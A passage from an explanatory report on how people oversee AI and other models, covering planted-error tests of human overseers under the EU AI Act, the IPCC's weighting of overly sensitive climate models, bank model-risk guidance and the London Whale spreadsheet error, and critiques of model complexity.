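In an invented example, if the direct effect were −6 percentage points, and trust and responsibility added 4 and 3 points, bad switches would rise by 1 point. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on good switches, in which people replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one. They randomly assigned the explanations but not people's trust or sense of responsibility, so the evidence about those two routes is weaker than evidence from a direct experimental comparison.

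These results are compatible because a person can see that a path crosses a wall, but a list of features that raised a price estimate doesn't show whether the estimate is right. Requiring an explanation for every output would therefore be a poor rule, and it would be better to require a link to evidence that the overseer can quickly check, such as the payslip behind an income figure.

### What a regulator could require now

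The evidence does not support making any one display or procedure compulsory for all high-risk systems. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, measures to improve people's reliance on AI had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that neither giving explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a clear difference to how well people and AI performed together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone.

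A regulator could instead require an organisation to test its oversight before relying on it, as Green proposed. The organisation would mix outputs known to be wrong into a set of ordinary cases, then give the whole set to the staff who will do the job, with their usual workload and sources of information. It would count the wrong outputs they accepted and the right ones they rejected. It should also compare these results with how the staff and the system each perform alone.

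The test needs enough planted errors to distinguish good overseers from poor ones. Suppose staff must catch at least half of the errors. With ten errors, a good overseer who catches 60% on average would fail about 17% of the time, and a poor one who catches 40% would pass about 37% of the time. With 100 errors, these chances fall to about 2% and 3%. An organisation could reach 100 errors by combining the results of several overseers, though the total might hide an overseer who checks nothing.

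Airports already do something similar, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether security staff notice them. Spreading the planted errors over months would be more realistic than a single test, because people will be more alert if they see an error in every third case than if they see one a month. The organisation would have to make sure no planted error affected a real person.

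Such a test would work well for medical images with known diagnoses but poorly for hiring, where people disagree about the right answer, and it would cost money. Laux and Ruschemeier doubted that lawmakers or standards bodies would want to require tests of every oversight arrangement. They proposed that the technical standards at least refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests are hard to apply to the duty of effective oversight.

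Standards bodies have since moved some way towards testing. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight published by the German standards institute DIN, has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Public consultation closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. If the EU adopts the final version as a harmonised standard, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

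Regulators could also require deployers to record overrides and to give overseers time, training on typical errors, and access to evidence from outside the system. These measures are cheaper than a full test and would make staff more likely to pass one. If staff still can't catch the planted errors, the organisation should stop presenting their oversight as a safeguard and decide whether the system is good enough to use without one.

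## How climate assessors and bank supervisors discount their models

Under the AI Act, a person judges a system's outputs one at a time. Climate scientists and bank supervisors more often have to decide how much to trust a whole model, sometimes decades before anyone can check its forecasts.

### A warmer generation of models

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses climate research for governments. For its 2021 report, modelling centres supplied results from a new generation of climate models known as CMIP6. The models differed widely in their climate sensitivity, which *Frequently Asked Questions* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) defines as the long-term warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air from its pre-industrial level.

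Sensitivity depends on how much more heat the Earth loses to space as it warms:

sensitivity = extra heat trapped by doubled CO₂ ÷ extra heat lost per degree of warming

Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square metre. The IPCC's best estimate is that each degree of warming increases the heat loss by 1.3 watts, so a doubling eventually warms the planet by 3°C. The warming would be 2.2°C if the figure were 1.8 watts and 4.9°C if it were 0.8 watts. A model that slightly underestimates the heat loss can therefore predict far too much warming.

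Clouds cause most of the disagreement between models. Many clouds are too small for a global model to simulate, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. Climate sensitivities in the new generation ran from about 1.8°C to 5.6°C. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), 18% of the models had sensitivities above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation.

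Some of the high values came from a more realistic treatment of clouds that mix ice and water. Improving one part of a model can make the whole less accurate if the old error was cancelling another.

### Combining the evidence

In its reports up to 2001, the IPCC based its estimates of climate sensitivity mainly on the values that climate models produced. In 2021 it stopped counting those values as direct evidence, mainly because scientists had already used the models to interpret all the other evidence, so including the values would have counted the models twice.

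The models are also not independent, because modelling centres share code. In an invented example, seven unrelated models have a sensitivity of 3°C, and three versions of an eighth model have 5.5°C. The plain average is 3.75°C, but counting the three versions as one model lowers it to about 3.3°C.

The IPCC used four lines of evidence instead. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.

| Evidence | Central estimate | Very likely range or limit |
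|---|---|---|
| Physical understanding | 3.4°C | 2.1–7.7°C |
| Warming since the 19th century | 2.5–3.5°C | above 1.8°C |
| Ancient climates | 3.3–3.4°C | above 1.5°C |
| Models compared with observed changes | 2.4–3.3°C | 1.5–5.0°C |
| All four combined | 3°C | 2–5°C |

For the first row, scientists estimated separately how clouds, water vapour, ice and other factors amplify or reduce warming. The second row is good evidence against low sensitivity but weaker evidence against high sensitivity, because air pollution has hidden some of the warming so far and the oceans are still heating up. Ancient climates, such as the last ice age, had time to settle, but scientists have to infer their temperatures from indirect evidence. For the fourth row, researchers looked across many models for a relation between sensitivity and something observable, such as warming since the 1970s, then used the observed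 value to estimate the real sensitivity.

Several imprecise estimates can rule out more together than any one can alone. If a climate sensitivity below 2°C starts with a 50% probability, and two independent lines of evidence would each alone reduce that to 10% (odds of 1 to 9), together they reduce it to about 1% (odds of 1 to 81). The IPCC's lines of evidence share some data and models, so it used judgment to set the combined range, to the nearest half degree, rather than simply multiplying odds. It noted that a statistical combination without the fourth line of evidence also gave an upper limit close to 5°C.

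The IPCC considered it likely (a probability of at least 66%) that climate sensitivity is between 2.5°C and 4°C. Its likely range in 2013 was 1.5–4.5°C, the same range an American panel proposed in 1979. James Hansen and colleagues disputed the narrower range in 2023, arguing largely from evidence about ancient climates that sensitivity is about 4.8°C.

### What to do with the hot models

Rejecting models merely because their sensitivity was outside the assessed range would have been circular, so the IPCC compared their results with observations. Some highly sensitive models reproduced the total warming since the 19th century, apparently because they also exaggerated the cooling from air pollution. They did worse on the period since 1975, when pollution had less influence on the trend, generally simulating more warming than was observed. The few that researchers had run for ancient climates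 also got the temperatures wrong.

To project global temperature, the IPCC weighted the new climate models by how well they matched past warming, then combined them with a much simpler model tuned to the assessed climate sensitivity. The resulting projections for 2100 are 0.2°C to 0.7°C cooler, depending on emissions, than a plain average of the new models.

The simpler method can't map future rainfall or heatwaves, so scientists who study them still need the full models. Many still average all of them. Climate scientists writing in Carbon Brief suggest leaving out models that warm too quickly or too slowly, which discards about 40% of them but nearly reproduces the IPCC's temperatures. Another option is to look at each model's predictions for a world that is, say, 2°C warmer, whatever year it reaches that point. This keeps the rainfall information from a model that warms too quickly while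 ignoring its timing.

RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, objected to the claim that the new generation of climate models "runs hot", because only some of them do. The models that do are also useful for studying unlikely disasters, since the IPCC could not rule out a climate sensitivity above 5°C.

### "Very likely" and "medium confidence"

The IPCC uses separate scales for probability and for how well founded a finding is. Its scientists rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to judge their confidence, on five levels from very low to very high. The 2–5°C range shows why both scales are useful. The IPCC gave it a probability of at least 90%, but had only medium confidence in the upper limit and high confidence in the lower one.

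Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's probability terms. David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2009 that people's interpretations of IPCC sentences differed from the official definitions even when they could look those definitions up. In 2014 the same group reported that people in 24 countries generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%, so someone who reads it as 70% will think the chance of being wrong is 30% rather than at most 10%.

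Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the misunderstanding. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* instead defines the terms in a footnote, though it also gives numerical ranges for many findings.

Modelling centres are preparing another generation of models, CMIP7, for the IPCC's seventh assessment. In early 2025 governments approved an outline for the assessment's volume on physical science. One chapter will cover emissions scenarios and future global temperatures, and another will cover abrupt changes and unlikely events with severe effects. The scientists writing the volume will again have to decide how much weight to give each model.

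### Challenging a bank's model

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value investments and estimate how much they could lose. In 2011, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risk of relying on these models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is usually known as SR 11-7.

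Under the guidance, banks were to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Staff who had not built a model and had no stake in its approval were to validate it by examining its design, monitoring its use and comparing its forecasts with what happened. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have a reason to look for faults, and have enough influence to get it changed.

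It also listed ways to allow for a model's uncertainty. A bank could adjust the output in a cautious direction, give it less weight, or use the model only alongside others. The IPCC did much the same with its climate models.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will fail to pay their debts. The office responsible was supposed to invest the bank's spare deposits safely. *A whale in shallow waters* (Valérian, 2017) describes how the office's London traders took such large positions that the press called one trader the "London Whale".

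JPMorgan limited each office's value at risk, an estimate of the loss that the office should exceed on only 5% of trading days. Under the existing model, one office's portfolio would have been well over its limit in January 2012. That office had been pressing since mid-2011 for a new model that would show less risk, and the bank adopted one late that month. A Senate investigation quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* found that the new model cut the calculated risk by half overnight. By the end of March, the face value of the positions had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion.

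The new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that one contained a formula error that lowered the value at risk. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the results would be:

correct: 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5%

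spreadsheet: 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8%

The mistake always halves the result, so markets looked about half as volatile as they were.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes should expose an error of this size within months. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and a model estimates value at risk at half its true level, losses will exceed the estimate on about 20% of days instead of 5%. Over 60 trading days, that means about 12 such losses instead of three. If the model were correct and the days were independent, 12 or more would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 such periods. But collecting 60 trading days of results takes almost three months, about as long as the portfolio took to triple.

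JPMorgan also had earlier warnings. Its model reviewers had noted that the manual process was "error prone", according to ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013), but they approved the model anyway. The bank's report, quoted by Calleam, found that the developer had never built a value-at-risk model before. A risk manager also dismissed a different risk model that had indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, almost exactly what the bank went on to lose.

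The spreadsheet did not cause the whole loss. Four American banks held 90% of the market for these contracts, and JPMorgan was the largest, so it could not sell quickly without moving prices against itself. A value at risk calculated from past price changes would have left out much of that danger even with the right formula. But under the old model, the traders would have had to explain, before they tripled their positions, why they were over their limit.

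SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the bank adopted the new model. The bank's reviewers found a real weakness in the model, but they lacked either the influence to stop it or the will to use that influence. The office that the limit was supposed to restrain had also helped choose how to measure its own risk.

### The 2026 revision

The OCC began to loosen its approach in 2025, when it told small banks they did not have to validate their models every year. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps independent criticism and the comparison of forecasts with outcomes, but is looser in other ways.

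| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Reviews of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use warrant |
| Simple spreadsheet arithmetic | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Supervisors will no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance would probably still cover JPMorgan's spreadsheets, because they were part of a statistical model, but it would not cover a formula like Robodebt's, which only divided income by 26.

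The agencies left out generative AI because it is new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published the same day, announced that the agencies would ask for comments on how banks use generative AI. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duty to manage risk still applies to these tools.

Supervisors have since started to fill the gap. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that an association of state regulators published questions and risk categories for examiners in September. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. Under it, the strength of a bank's controls could depend on how much harm a failure would do rather than on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that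 can move money may need closer supervision than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC's framework distinguishes a person who approves each action beforehand from one who monitors the system and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework does not bind banks. Most of the framework's suggestions describe what a bank "may" do.

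### When validation becomes paperwork

Banks had complained for years about how supervisors applied the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the government that inconsistent interpretation was a barrier to using AI. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, claims that examiners treated the guidance as a checklist and cited banks for gaps such as missing validation documents. Both speak for the people who do the work, but the danger they describe is real, because a validator who must complete a long file for every model has less time to find the one that could make the bank fail.

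The London Whale case partly supports this complaint, since a formal review had recorded the model's weakness and the bank used the model anyway. But removing the threat of criticism could make the problem worse. A junior validator who objects to a profitable desk's model has more influence if managers know that a supervisor will ask what happened to the objection. The success of the 2026 guidance will depend on whether banks use their new freedom to examine important models more closely or just to examine fewer models.

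### Bigger models, untested uncertainty

Andrea Saltelli, a researcher who studies how to test models, has criticised making models more detailed without checking how uncertain they become. He and 21 colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2020 that modellers should match a model's complexity to what they know, and publish how its results change when its assumptions change.

Modellers often test assumptions by changing one at a time and holding the others at their usual values. Saltelli and Paola Annoni showed in 2010 that this method misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. With two uncertain inputs, the possible combinations fill a square. Changing one input at a time from the centre stays within the largest circle that fits inside, which covers 79% of the square but misses the corners, where both inputs are extreme. With three inputs, a ball covers 52%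 of a cube, and with ten inputs the equivalent share is 0.25%. A later review by Saltelli and colleagues found that 42% of the highly cited studies they examined had not explored their inputs properly.

Adding detail to a model can also make its result less certain. Suppose a model multiplies several quantities, each with an independent error of about 10%. The result has an error of about 20% with four quantities and a little over 50% with 25. A simpler model isn't necessarily better, because it may leave out something important, and its stated uncertainty doesn't include the error from that omission.

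Climate models partly support Saltelli's concern. Despite decades of added detail, their estimates of climate sensitivity have not converged, and those from the newest generation vary more than those from the one before it. A large model also takes too much computing time to run for every plausible combination of assumptions. The IPCC's simpler model can run thousands of times, which makes it better suited to estimating the uncertainty in global temperature, but questions about regional rainfall still require the detailed models.

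### Leaving "model land"

The statistician Erica Thompson calls the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are all true "model land". In her book *Escape from Model Land* (2022), she argues that people often apply a probability calculated there to the real world without asking whether it still holds. In August 2007, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that markets had moved by 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If prices followed a bell curve, nobody should expect to see even one such move in the lifetime of the universe, so the moves were evidence against that model.

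In 2019, Thompson and Leonard Smith described two ways to relate a model's results to the real world. If a model repeatedly makes the same kind of forecast under similar conditions, people can compare its forecasts with the outcomes, as they do with weather forecasts. If it describes conditions that nobody has yet observed, they need expert judgment about what it might be missing. The IPCC applied such judgment in 2013. Its range for future warming covered about 90% of model results, but it rated the range only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, to allow for errors that all the models might share.

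Experts can be overconfident too, and the work of Meehl and Dawes gives good reason to distrust people who adjust a formula at their own discretion. The IPCC's scientists instead applied one stated discount to all the models, so other scientists could see and dispute it.

### Losses too rare to check

A trading desk gets a new outcome every day, so a bank can soon tell whether its value at risk is roughly right. Other bank models concern much rarer events. International capital rules require large banks that use their own credit models to hold enough capital for a loss so large that it should occur only once in 1,000 years. Even if such losses actually occurred once in 100 years, ten times as often, there would be a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that 30 years of records contained none, so a record without one is very weak evidence that the model is right.

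Climate scientists have even fewer outcomes to check their models against, because there is only one Earth and projections for 2100 can't be tested yet. They can make up for this with evidence from ice ages, satellite measurements and the physics of clouds, which doesn't come only from the models. A bank has no evidence that good about a crisis unlike any in its records. It can calculate its losses in severe scenarios, but people have to use their judgment to devise those scenarios.

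Rival models help only if they can be wrong in different ways. JPMorgan's second risk model differed from its first and would have been very useful if managers had believed it. Banks that buy AI from the same few suppliers may have no independent model to compare it with. The supplier may also withhold the code and the data, or change the model after the bank has tested it. A bank can still test the model on its own past cases, but its validators can't see how many competitors depend on the same one. A supervisor that oversees all of these banks can find out by asking each which model it uses and comparing the answers.
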